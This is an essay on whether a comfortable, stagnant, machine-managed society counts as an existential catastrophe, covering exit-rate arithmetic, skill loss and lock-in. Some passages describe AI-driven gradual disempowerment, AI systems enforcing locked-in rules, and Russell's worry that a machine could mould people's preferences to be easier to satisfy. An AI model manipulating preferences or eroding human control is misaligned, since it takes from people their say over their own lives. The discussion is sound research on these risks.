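Suppose instead that the machines looking after everyone are as advanced as physics allows. Daily life is the same, but humanity has reached technological maturity, so this is no longer stagnation in Bostrom's sense. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it were a flawed realization. Bostrom says such a future must be "dismally" flawed, meaning that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could have had. His examples include minds that are far less happy than they might have been, and a world of very happy minds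 that lacks some other crucial ingredient. A hedonist might deny that the second world is flawed.

So two societies with the same daily life can belong to different classes because one has better technology. We need a theory of what is valuable to classify the high-technology society, but not to classify the low-technology plateau. Bostrom also explains "irremediably" as meaning that people cannot feasibly fix the flaw later, which leaves it unclear whether a flaw is irremediable if people could fix it but never want to.

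### Dystopias that people want

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) groups existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". He divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives examples of each kind.

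In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop following it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want the system. Bostrom's example is a future in which people have handed everything over to software that turns out not to be conscious. That future appears to thrive, but it contains nobody whose life could go well or badly.

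The never-ending plateau would usually be a desired dystopia, if it is a dystopia, but it could also be partly undesired. People might all prefer a society in which everyone made an effort, yet stay idle because each sees little point in composing symphonies without an audience or doing physics without colleagues. To escape, they would need a way to start together, whereas people who truly prefer idleness would need to want something different.

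The plateau is less clearly a dystopia, because a world full of healthy, contented people doesn't seem to have "little or no value". The EA Forum entry uses a looser test, that a dystopia lacks most of the value a world could have. According to the entry, classical utilitarians might therefore call a world dystopian even if everyone permanently enjoyed the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world designed for positive experience would be so much better. Such a permanently privileged world is very close to the never-ending plateau. The 300-year plateau is not a dystopia by either test, since people recover from it.

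### A matter of degree

Requiring an existential catastrophe to be permanent is awkward when a bad state has a slight chance of ending. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But refusing to call it one leaves out exactly the kind of event the concept was meant to help us avoid.

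Under one proposed definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a future in which society keeps developing is worth 100, a permanent plateau 10, and extinction 0. A society that is certain to keep developing has an expected value of 100. If it then enters a comfortable plateau with a 20 per cent chance of ever leaving, its expected value falls to (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 10) = 28. If something later removes that chance, its expected value falls to 10. On this definition the society would have suffered two existential catastrophes, because it lost 72 per cent of its expected value when it entered the plateau and 64 per cent of the remainder when it lost the chance to leave.

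If the society escapes instead, expected value rises from 28 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that either 50 or 90 per cent would be a reasonable threshold for the fraction. Entering the plateau in the example counts as a catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold but not at 90. If the right score for a permanent plateau were 60 instead of 10, entering it would not count at either threshold. Whether entering the plateau is a catastrophe therefore depends on how good comfortable lives are as well as on the chance of leaving.

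Greaves also explains why we shouldn't measure humanity's potential by the best future that is still possible. Suppose a global dictatorship has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so by that measure nothing has been lost. The same would be true of a plateau that people had a 1 per cent chance of leaving.

The people affected may be wrong about their chances. In another of Greaves's examples, a resistance movement hopes to overthrow a dictatorship, but only the dictators' inner circle knows that their technology has made this impossible. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, not when everyone found out. Likewise, a historian who proved in the plateau's fourth century that it would never end would not make things worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord get this result by using objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards probabilities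 based on the available evidence, but would use them to assess the difference an event would make if it happened, rather than what we would learn from it.

On the expected-value approach, if a plateau is sure to end after 300 years, the only loss is what people miss in the meantime. Those 300 years are 30 per cent of a future that lasts a thousand years, but only 0.03 per cent of one that lasts a million.

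### Could leave, but won't

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill thinks that the term "lock-in", which suggests that change is impossible, leaves out some of the most important cases, in which the people in power could change society but never do. A comfortable, stagnant society whose universities are open but empty would be one such case.

We could instead call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. *what is lock in*, a collection of definitions, attributes this one to Stafforini and Vandermerwe. It applies whether people are unable or unwilling to leave their situation. But MacAskill notes that a society can also be stuck in a cycle of booms and busts, where hardly anything stays the same for long. An event may also shape the distant future without fixing any particular state. For example, it could matter for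 a very long time whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, even if the winner's system of government later changed completely.

MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in*. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

1. Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
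2. After that time, there is much less uncertainty, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

The start of the never-ending plateau is a lock-in under this definition if the future was open beforehand and endless idleness is by far the most likely outcome afterwards. This holds whether people can't leave the plateau or just never will. The start of the 300-year plateau does not lock in stagnation, though it might lock in something else, for instance if only one religion survived the plateau. Lock-in can also be good, since a society might become almost certain to flourish.

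*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the concept of permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of getting it back. They note that this could happen while people survive and prosper. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough, because people may still be able to overrule the machines, replace them or revise the arrangement. So people in a stagnant civilisation who could take back control next week are not permanently disempowered, even if they put it off for ten thousand years.

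This is a reasonable way to think about freedom, and perhaps about who is to blame. But whether a society will recover depends on how likely somebody is to use the exit, because an exit that nobody ever uses is no better for recovery than a locked one.

### The exit rate

The exit rate is the chance, in a given century, that a stagnant society starts developing again. If it is always 1 per cent, the chance that the society is still stagnant after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ. The average wait is 1/0.01 = 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. Half of such societies would start developing again within 69 centuries, and only about one in 23,000 would still be stagnant after 1,000 centuries. At this constant rate, the chance that a society stays stagnant forever is zero.

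Now suppose that the exit rate starts at 10 per cent and halves every century. The chance of never leaving is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

This society is ten times as likely to leave in its first century as the one with the steady rate, but it has roughly a four in five chance of never leaving. About nine-tenths of its total chance of leaving falls in the first three centuries. At the start of the fourth, its chance of ever leaving is only 2.5 per cent. Its exit rate is then 1.25 per cent, still slightly higher than the steady society's 1 per cent, so someone who compared only the current rates would wrongly think it had the better prospects.

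A society may stay stagnant forever only if its exit rate falls fast enough. The test is to add up the exit rates for all future centuries. If the total is finite, the society may stay forever, but if it grows without limit, the society almost surely leaves in the end. For example, if the rate starts at 10 per cent and halves each century, the total 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20 percentage points, so the society may never leave. If the rate is instead 10 per cent in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, it still falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit and the society almost surely leaves.

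| Exit rate per century | Still stagnant after 3 centuries | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each century | 83% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 … | 83% | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is not very comforting, because a society with this slowly falling rate would still have about a 19 per cent chance of being stagnant in around a billion years. Bostrom notes that the sun will probably make the earth uninhabitable by about then. In practice, how quickly the exit rate falls matters as well as whether the total is limited.

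The halving-rate example also shows that a society can go from recoverable to irrecoverable without any disaster. At first it has about a 19 per cent chance of leaving, which is low but realistic. After three uneventful centuries, it will almost certainly stay where it is, and its expected value on the illustrative scores has fallen from about 27 to about 12. A definition based on a catastrophic event could easily exclude this case. One of the definitions Greaves considers would include it, because it measures the loss of expected value between two dates.

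Nobody knows a society's exit rate, and this uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose we think the rate is equally likely to be a constant 1 per cent per century or always zero. We should then give the society a 50 per cent chance of leaving eventually. If it is still stagnant after 100 centuries, that is evidence for the zero rate, and we should lower our estimate to 27 per cent, then to under 5 per cent after 300 centuries. The longer a plateau has lasted, the less reason we have to expect it to end, even if its true exit rate has never changed.

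### Dying out while waiting

The stagnant society might go extinct before it starts developing again, a risk we have ignored so far. Suppose that each century it has a constant chance *p* of starting to develop again and a constant chance *r* of going extinct. The chance that stagnation ends in a given century is then about *p* + *r*, so the chance that it ends in development is roughly *p*/(*p* + *r*). If *p* and *r* are both 1 per cent, that chance is one half. If *p* is 1 per cent and *r* is 0.1 per cent, it is about 91 per cent, and if those values are swapped, it is about 9 per cent.

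Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same mathematics to argue that stagnation is dangerous. In their simplest model, the risk of catastrophe at any time depends on the level of technology and is never zero. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total risk, added up over all future time, is finite. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays constant, so the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually. They imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The risk per year might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such setbacks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

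How soon this would happen depends on *r*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, carry an extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. If that were the only danger, a society with an exit rate of 1 per cent would have about a 99 per cent chance of leaving the plateau before going extinct. Risks from human technology are probably much larger. Bostrom says researchers often put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warns that the figures are largely subjective and thinks most of the danger lies in technology that does not yet exist. If a tenth of that risk came from existing technology and remained on the plateau as a risk of extinction, *r* would be 1 to 2 per cent, and a society with a 1 per cent exit rate would have a one-third to one-half chance of leaving first.

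A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of the paper, suggested that if growth stopped for a thousand years, existential risk would drop to nearly zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation can reduce risk if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. In that case, each invention carries a one-time risk, which a society avoids once it stops inventing. But a world that still had nuclear weapons would face some danger from having them, so the risk seems unlikely to disappear completely.

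In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero, and may be high. Growth can bring technical solutions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. People on a comfortable plateau may already be rich enough to spend heavily on safety, which would keep *r* low, but they would lack any protection that nobody had invented before progress stopped.

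The formula also omits what happens after a society leaves a bad state. The society may develop new weapons and destroy itself a century later, so the chance of leaving is not the same as the chance of reaching a good future.

A constant extinction risk matters most when the exit rate is falling. In the earlier example of a halving exit rate, adding an extinction risk of 1 per cent a century gives the society about an 18.5 per cent chance of developing again and an 81.5 per cent chance of dying out. A plateau could last forever only if the extinction risk were zero or fell towards zero fast enough, so a realistic plateau that the society never escapes ends in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano destroys agriculture and kills everyone. In their view, the worst of the damage happened when escape became impossible, long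 before the eruption.

### Does a plateau have to end?

Bostrom argues that a plateau becomes less likely the longer the period we consider. For a plateau to last, technology has to stay above the minimum people need to survive and below technological maturity, which he thinks is a narrow range compared with all possible levels. Given long enough, something will probably push a society out of that range, either up to maturity or down to a collapse from which it never recovers, and perhaps to extinction.

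This argument assumes that the chance of leaving the range doesn't fall too quickly. If the chance never drops below some fixed positive level, however small, then every plateau almost surely ends. If the only way out were the one whose rate keeps halving, a longer period would make little difference, since the chance of having left is about 17 per cent after three centuries and never rises above about 19 per cent. Bostrom himself describes a case where the exit rate could be zero, a global regime that uses surveillance and mind-altering chemicals to make its own overthrow impossible.

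Natural disasters set a minimum chance that a plateau will give way to something worse, at least for a society confined to one planet whose defences never improve. So Bostrom is probably right that such a plateau would end. But this doesn't make recovery likely, because an asteroid can end the plateau even if the society's people never change their minds.

The best reason to expect a steady exit rate is that societies have always changed. MacAskill doubts that this will continue, and compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He argues that much of the change so far has come from conditions that could disappear, such as the deaths of rulers, pressure from rival countries and the arrival of new technology. A stagnant society has already lost new technology as a source of change, so its exit rate is probably lower than the rate at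 which past societies changed.

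## What could keep a comfortable society from changing course?

In the third century of a comfortable stagnation, a sixteen-year-old girl might find an old physics textbook and decide to build a particle detector. Her society will start developing again if enough people like her succeed. To succeed, she has to want something that nobody around her wants. She also needs a teacher, or at least a library, and machines she can take apart, and whoever controls the workshops and the electricity has to let her use them.

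A society's exit rate depends on how many people try to change its course and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people try each century, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of setting off a wider revival. The exit rate is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If wants shrink until only 100 people try, and lost knowledge cuts each one's chance to one in 100,000, the rate falls to about 0.1 per cent. These two tenfold reductions lower the exit rate almost a hundredfold, so a society could become very hard to leave even if no single obstacle was enough to make it so.

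### Wants that shrink over generations

Adults may drop the ambitions they grew up with once they no longer need them, and their children learn what to want by watching their parents. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) suggests that we form our preferences partly by adopting those that would explain the behavior of people around us. A child who never sees an adult struggle with a hard problem may conclude that people don't want hard problems.

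Schools and prizes could disappear next. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or about ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thinks they did it mostly because they had to, and that grades, praise and Nobel prizes exist because competence was useful. Once competence stops being useful, he expects the whole system to decay quickly unless people act to keep it.

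His evidence for this is thin. He points out that children who grow up in the wild do not take up physics, but those children also lack language and company. Henry Cavendish was one of the richest men in Britain and spent his life on experiments he had no need to do. But he lived among people who admired experiments, and ten generations into a plateau, people may no longer admire them.

Machines could speed up the process. Russell warns that a machine whose job is to satisfy people's preferences might gradually mould those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. This would require no malice, since the change would make the machine's job easier.

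A simple calculation suggests that imitation alone would not keep a society from changing course. Suppose half of the first generation is ambitious, and the ambitious share falls by 30 per cent with each new generation. After twelve generations, or about 300 years, 0.7 per cent are still ambitious. But if 1 per cent of the other children in each generation become ambitious for no obvious reason, the share settles at about 3 per cent instead, or about 30 million people in a population of one billion. In the long run, the most important factors are whether such people keep appearing and whether they can act on their ambition.

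### Knowledge that nobody uses

Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for what happens to people when machines take over the running of their civilisation. As Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises it, people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own society, and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task that people can.)

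Enfeeblement can reinforce itself, because each task that people hand over makes the next one a little harder to do unaided. Grey and Segerie add that people may also lose the judgment to recognise bad advice, and so stop noticing when they ought to take a task back. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how automated processes make the world more complicated while people become less able to understand it.

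Machines could be built to prevent this. In the interview, Russell compares a well-designed machine to a parent who at some point refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. But this safeguard would last only as long as people still want to exert themselves. Russell points out that exertion is tiring, so people may choose machines that are slightly more helpful than is good for them, and later choose slightly more helpful ones again.

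*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss in which people stay fairly independent until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then quickly become dependent. In the model, people keep most of their ability if they do 20 per cent of tasks without AI. Unreliable machines also protect people's skills, because every breakdown forces them to work for themselves. There is little reason to trust the exact threshold, since nobody has observed a whole society crossing it. But the effect of breakdowns is plausible, and it implies that a stagnant society would find it harder to change course if its machines never failed than if they failed regularly.

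A society can keep a skill that many of its members forget, but it loses the skill when too few people learn it well. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this idea to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. He argued that over about 8,000 years Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills and tools, probably including bone tools, nets, barbed spears and warm clothing.

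In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy is worse than the original, but copies vary, and with enough learners a few will be better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely copies vary. The skill survives only if *N* is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, that means about 1,700 learners. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it means about 4,600. A group of 3,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one. As the textbook chapter *Demography* explains, the same way of learning can improve simple skills while complex ones deteriorate.

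Archaeologists dispute nearly every part of this account. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. Henrich (2006) answered that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge. Some of the tools on Henrich's list may never have reached Tasmania, and others seem to have disappeared thousands of years after the separation, which could reflect a change of diet or climate. Some researchers doubt that population size explains changes in tool complexity at all.

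The model is still useful for thinking about a plateau because *N* is the number of people trying to learn a skill, not the total population. A world of eight billion might contain only 3,000 people who are learning to design computer chips. Books and recordings would make copying more accurate, so a literate society should need fewer learners than the Tasmanians did. However, the Tasmanians were not a comfortable society, and Henrich does not suggest that they stopped trying to learn, since in his account people can lose skills they still want.

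Lost knowledge can also make a plateau more dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that weakened people might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. This would make a society more likely to die out before it recovers. As a precaution, the paper proposes continually measuring attention span, numeracy, literacy, memory and social skills so that people would notice a widespread decline.

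### Losing the capacity to care

Rousse thinks that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. People who lose knowledge can try to relearn it if it matters to them. The deeper danger, in Rousse's view, is that less and less will matter to them. By "care" he means being involved with people and projects that matter to you, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice:

- Receptivity is being open to something you had not planned to care about, as the girl was when she found the textbook.
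- Articulation is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can use. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women to organise against treatment they had found hard to name.
- Commitment under uncertainty is staking yourself on a project that may fail, and that may change you along the way.
- Coordination is making requests and promises, repairing misunderstandings and holding one another to account.

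An AI assistant that picks the best option, drafts your letters and arranges your meetings leaves you fewer chances to practise choosing, expressing yourself and organising with others. The last two skills most directly affect how likely a society is to leave a plateau. Many people on a plateau might privately find it stifling, but if they can't put this into words or organise with each other, their discontent never becomes a movement.

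Rousse offers a philosophical argument and reports no data on whether people are losing these skills. A society can also stagnate without losing care. Rousse says that care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their business as much as doctors do about theirs. It seems to be neutral with regard to progress too. People might be devoted to their children, gardens and football clubs, keep all four skills, and never invent anything. Such a society would probably change course more easily than one where nothing matters to anybody, because its people could still come to care about something new.

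### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if the girl's generation wants change and knows how to bring it about, it might lack the power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Workers can strike, consumers can shop elsewhere, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

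Kulveit and colleagues describe how this leverage could disappear without any AI system plotting to seize power:

1. AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, so firms that insist on employing people lose out to firms that don't.
2. Wages dry up, and people come to live on investments or on payments from the state.
3. The state now draws its revenue from AI companies rather than from workers, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or keep their goodwill.
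4. Machines replace police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order, and help the state to predict protests and stop them early.
5. People still vote, but they have little leverage if the state ignores them.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version "relative disempowerment". People stay rich, crime falls and public services improve, but humans have less and less say over what happens. The economy might grow very fast, so technology need not stagnate, but people could easily be comfortable and do little. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life ever falls below today's.

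Their evidence for the third step comes from oil states. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, authoritarian governments needed educated workers, paid for schools, and gave way to democracy about two generations later. Norway, however, has great oil wealth and remains thoroughly democratic. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades.

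A generous payment to everyone would replace lost income, but it may make the problem worse by making people dependent on the state just as it comes to rely on them less. Comfort could also remove a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues note that communities with very harmful customs have tended to lose out to their rivals, which limited how far those customs could spread. A village that stopped working would once have gone hungry, but if machines feed everyone, a culture of idleness can continue for as long as the machines keep running.

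*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, takes the more hopeful view that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. Whether those remedies are enough depends on whether voting still changes anything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose effective influence while keeping formal authority, through many decisions that are each reasonable.

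### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of scenario for treating people as onlookers. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing a society in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and people slide towards disempowerment with little opposition. He thinks this ignores how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win protection against AI. Psychologists also find that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it, a response called reactance.

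Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to hand the same powers to machines at the same speed. If five regions each had an independent 80 per cent chance of becoming disempowered, the chance of it happening to all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The true figure would be higher because real regions are under pressure to keep up with one another, so their outcomes are not independent.

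His historical examples are weaker than they look. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of leverage will disappear, so past successful strikes are little evidence that people could still win concessions once nobody needs their work.

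The critique is stronger on timing. People can resist while they still have leverage, and they may do so early because they expect to lose it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", in which society's response to an expected AI breakthrough changes what happens before the breakthrough arrives. A smooth, unopposed slide therefore seems unlikely.

But the critique works better against a miserable future than a comfortable one. Most of the resistance Jedlička describes starts with a grievance, such as losing a job or being shut out. He says redistribution could prevent such conflicts, and that Europe's welfare states may be especially good at absorbing the shock. If he is right, generous welfare would remove one of the main forces that might have turned a society away from disempowerment. Reactance would also fade, because people born into dependence never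 experienced losing a freedom.

Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenarios could unfold roughly as described for a long time before a revolt interrupts them, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could lose control for good. His paper therefore gives us reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable and to expect a struggle at the beginning, but much less reason to expect one after two centuries of comfort.

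### Contentment by design

So far, restless people have kept being born, even if few of them succeed. More advanced technology might change that. In his Forethought essay on lock-in, MacAskill describes several ways people might lock in their values for a very long time. He mostly has rulers and ideologies in mind, but each of these methods could also preserve comfortable stagnation.

Parents might choose their children's temperaments. They would want their children to be happy, and a contented child has an easier life than a restless one. If nearly every family chose contentment, almost no children would be born ambitious by chance, even though nobody had planned this. MacAskill notes that a dictator who could design his subjects would not need to watch them, since they would never rebel. Similarly, a society that designed its children to be contented would not need to stop them from leaving.

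Adults might also alter their own preferences. Someone tired of feeling that she ought to achieve more could remove the feeling and any wish to have it back. She would then have no reason to undo the change.

Very long lives would also slow change. MacAskill quotes the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. In a stable population of one billion, about 1.25 billion people are born every century if people live for 80 years, but only 10 million if they live for 10,000 years. That means 125 times fewer newcomers to bring a fresh perspective.

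Finally, AI could enforce rules indefinitely. A world government might give an AI system the goal of upholding a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. The government could load the original copy from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. A society that cared above all about safety might use such a system to ban risky research, and the ban would stay in force after everyone who had reasons for it was gone.

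A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who could hold power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, then another forty, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting through ten of these doubling periods, or 10,230 years.

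The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he responds to an earlier version of the argument by saying that living forever does not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot, and old software tends to stop working properly. He adds that a power ruling the whole earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

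Hanson's examples are good evidence that long life alone would not preserve a plateau. They are weaker evidence against MacAskill's full proposal, because no firm has ever been able to consult a perfect copy of its founder. No one knows whether such a copy would work. Even a faithful AI guardian would have to apply old rules to situations that nobody foresaw, and its interpretation of those rules could drift. These technologies could bring the exit rate close to zero, but only if they worked much better than any institution has so far.

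### A closed country that opened

Tokugawa Japan is the usual historical example of a society that chose peace over change and later changed course. The Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s, after more than a century of civil war. In the 1630s its shoguns, or military rulers, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the only Europeans they allowed to trade were the Dutch, on a small island at Nagasaki. The country then had two centuries of almost unbroken peace. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. In 1868 a new government replaced the shoguns, and within a few decades it had industrialised the country.

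Historians have qualified almost all of this. Ronald Toby argued in 1984 that Japan was never really closed, because the shoguns maintained diplomacy with Korea and trade with Chinese merchants. It wasn't clearly stagnant either. Its population hardly grew between the 1720s and the 1840s, but Susan Hanley and Kozo Yamamura argued in 1977 that living standards rose, and towns, commerce and schools expanded. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed very large numbers of people, so life certainly wasn't comfortable for everyone.

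Historians also disagree about how much Perry mattered. The men who overthrew the shoguns came largely from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains with long-standing grievances against the Tokugawa. Some of their allies had studied Western medicine and gunnery from Dutch books, which the shoguns had allowed in more freely since 1720. Qing China faced Western gunboats earlier but industrialised much more slowly, so an outside shock was not enough. Japan seems to have changed quickly because it already had a restless minority, rival centres of power and useful knowledge.

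If the whole world stagnated, no outside power could force it to change, as Perry did in Japan. Whether similar pressure could come from within would depend on how much variety remained. Hanson fears that any central power strong enough to limit competition between societies would also freeze their values. But countries that keep one another from stagnating may also go to war, so preserving rivals to guard against permanent stagnation may raise the risk of physical harm.

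Outside contact can also destroy the society it reaches. British colonists began settling Tasmania in 1803. They brought tools the islanders lacked, along with violence and disease that killed most of the islanders within a few decades.

### Arrangements that expire

A society could also plan regular chances to change course. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every twenty years. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea long before, writing to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after nineteen years because the earth belongs to the living generation.

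MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

If a ban on risky research lasts until someone repeals it, a passive society will keep it. An expiry date helps such a society change course because the ban lapses unless someone renews it. Over 300 years, a twenty-year law comes up for renewal fifteen times, and if each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 26 per cent. However, an uninterested parliament might renew the law every time without discussion, or ask a machine to do it. Even if the ban lapses, somebody must still want to do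 the research.

### Losing the means and losing the wish

Survivors of a physical disaster usually want to rebuild without being told to, because they are cold and hungry and remember what they had. In Hiroshima, a tram line was running again three days after the atomic bomb, though survivors there could draw on help from the rest of the country. Survivors of a worldwide disaster would have no such help, and if Henrich's model is even roughly right, they might also be too few to keep up complex skills. So after a large enough disaster, people could still want to rebuild but lack the means.

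A comfortable society could fail to change course because hardly anyone has a reason to start, even though it still has libraries, workshops and billions of people. Hunger drives the survivors of a disaster back to work, but comfortable people face no comparable pressure.

Comfort may not always be harder to recover from than physical harm. A lost wish can return in an afternoon, as it did for the girl with the textbook, but regaining the ability to make computer chips would take much longer. Still, people who have the wish can often recover lost means. Around 2000, the American government found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept poor records and most of the experts had left. It worked out the process again after spending years and tens of millions of dollars. Having the means is a less reliable way to restore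 a lost wish, since people can have a full library and still not want to read.

How long the comfort lasts matters a great deal. In the first generations of stagnation, people have lost little except the habit of effort, and a few enthusiasts could revive whatever else had lapsed. Over time, people forget what they don't use and come to rely on machines that nobody can repair. If the machines then fail, the survivors will immediately want to rebuild, as people do after any disaster, but they may no longer know how.

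## Are the imagined utopias and machine-managed worlds bad futures?

E. M. Forster imagined a breakdown like this in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Each person lives alone in a small underground room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people and dislikes leaving her armchair. When the Machine begins to fail, the music jars and the fruit tastes mouldy, and people complain at first, then get used to it. Eventually the air and light fail too, and everyone in the tunnels dies because nobody understands the Machine as a whole.

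Stories are useful here because they describe comfortable worlds in enough detail to examine, though they aren't evidence of what would happen, since the author decides that. We can ask the same four questions about each world: what the inhabitants have, what they are missing (and on which theory of well-being that matters), whether they could leave, and who decides how they live.

### Forster's tunnels and Huxley's islands

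Before the collapse, Vashti has safety, company of a sort and all the lectures she wants. A simple hedonist would find little wrong with her life apart from her irritability. On an objective-list theory, she lacks much. She hardly ever touches another person and has seen almost nothing of the world for herself, and her duties as a mother ended when her son Kuno was born.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," people can visit the surface only with a permit and a respirator. Kuno strengthens his legs by walking, climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without permission, and learns that he may be expelled to the surface, a punishment that normally kills. The authorities later abolish respirators, and hardly anyone objects. A Central Committee announces such changes, but Forster compares its members to kings who announced wars they had not really caused. The changes happen because people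 keep wanting a little more comfort, and nobody chooses the result.

In Forster's story, Kuno has seen people living on the surface, and he expects them to carry on after the machine that runs the tunnels stops. So humanity may recover, though nobody in the tunnels does.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten World Controllers run a state in which technicians grow babies in bottles and condition them for one of five castes. Adults have work that suits them, plenty of sex and entertainment, and soma, a drug that lifts their mood without a hangover. They stay youthful until they die at about sixty. They have no families or serious art, and the Controllers suppress open-ended science because a discovery might upset the social order.

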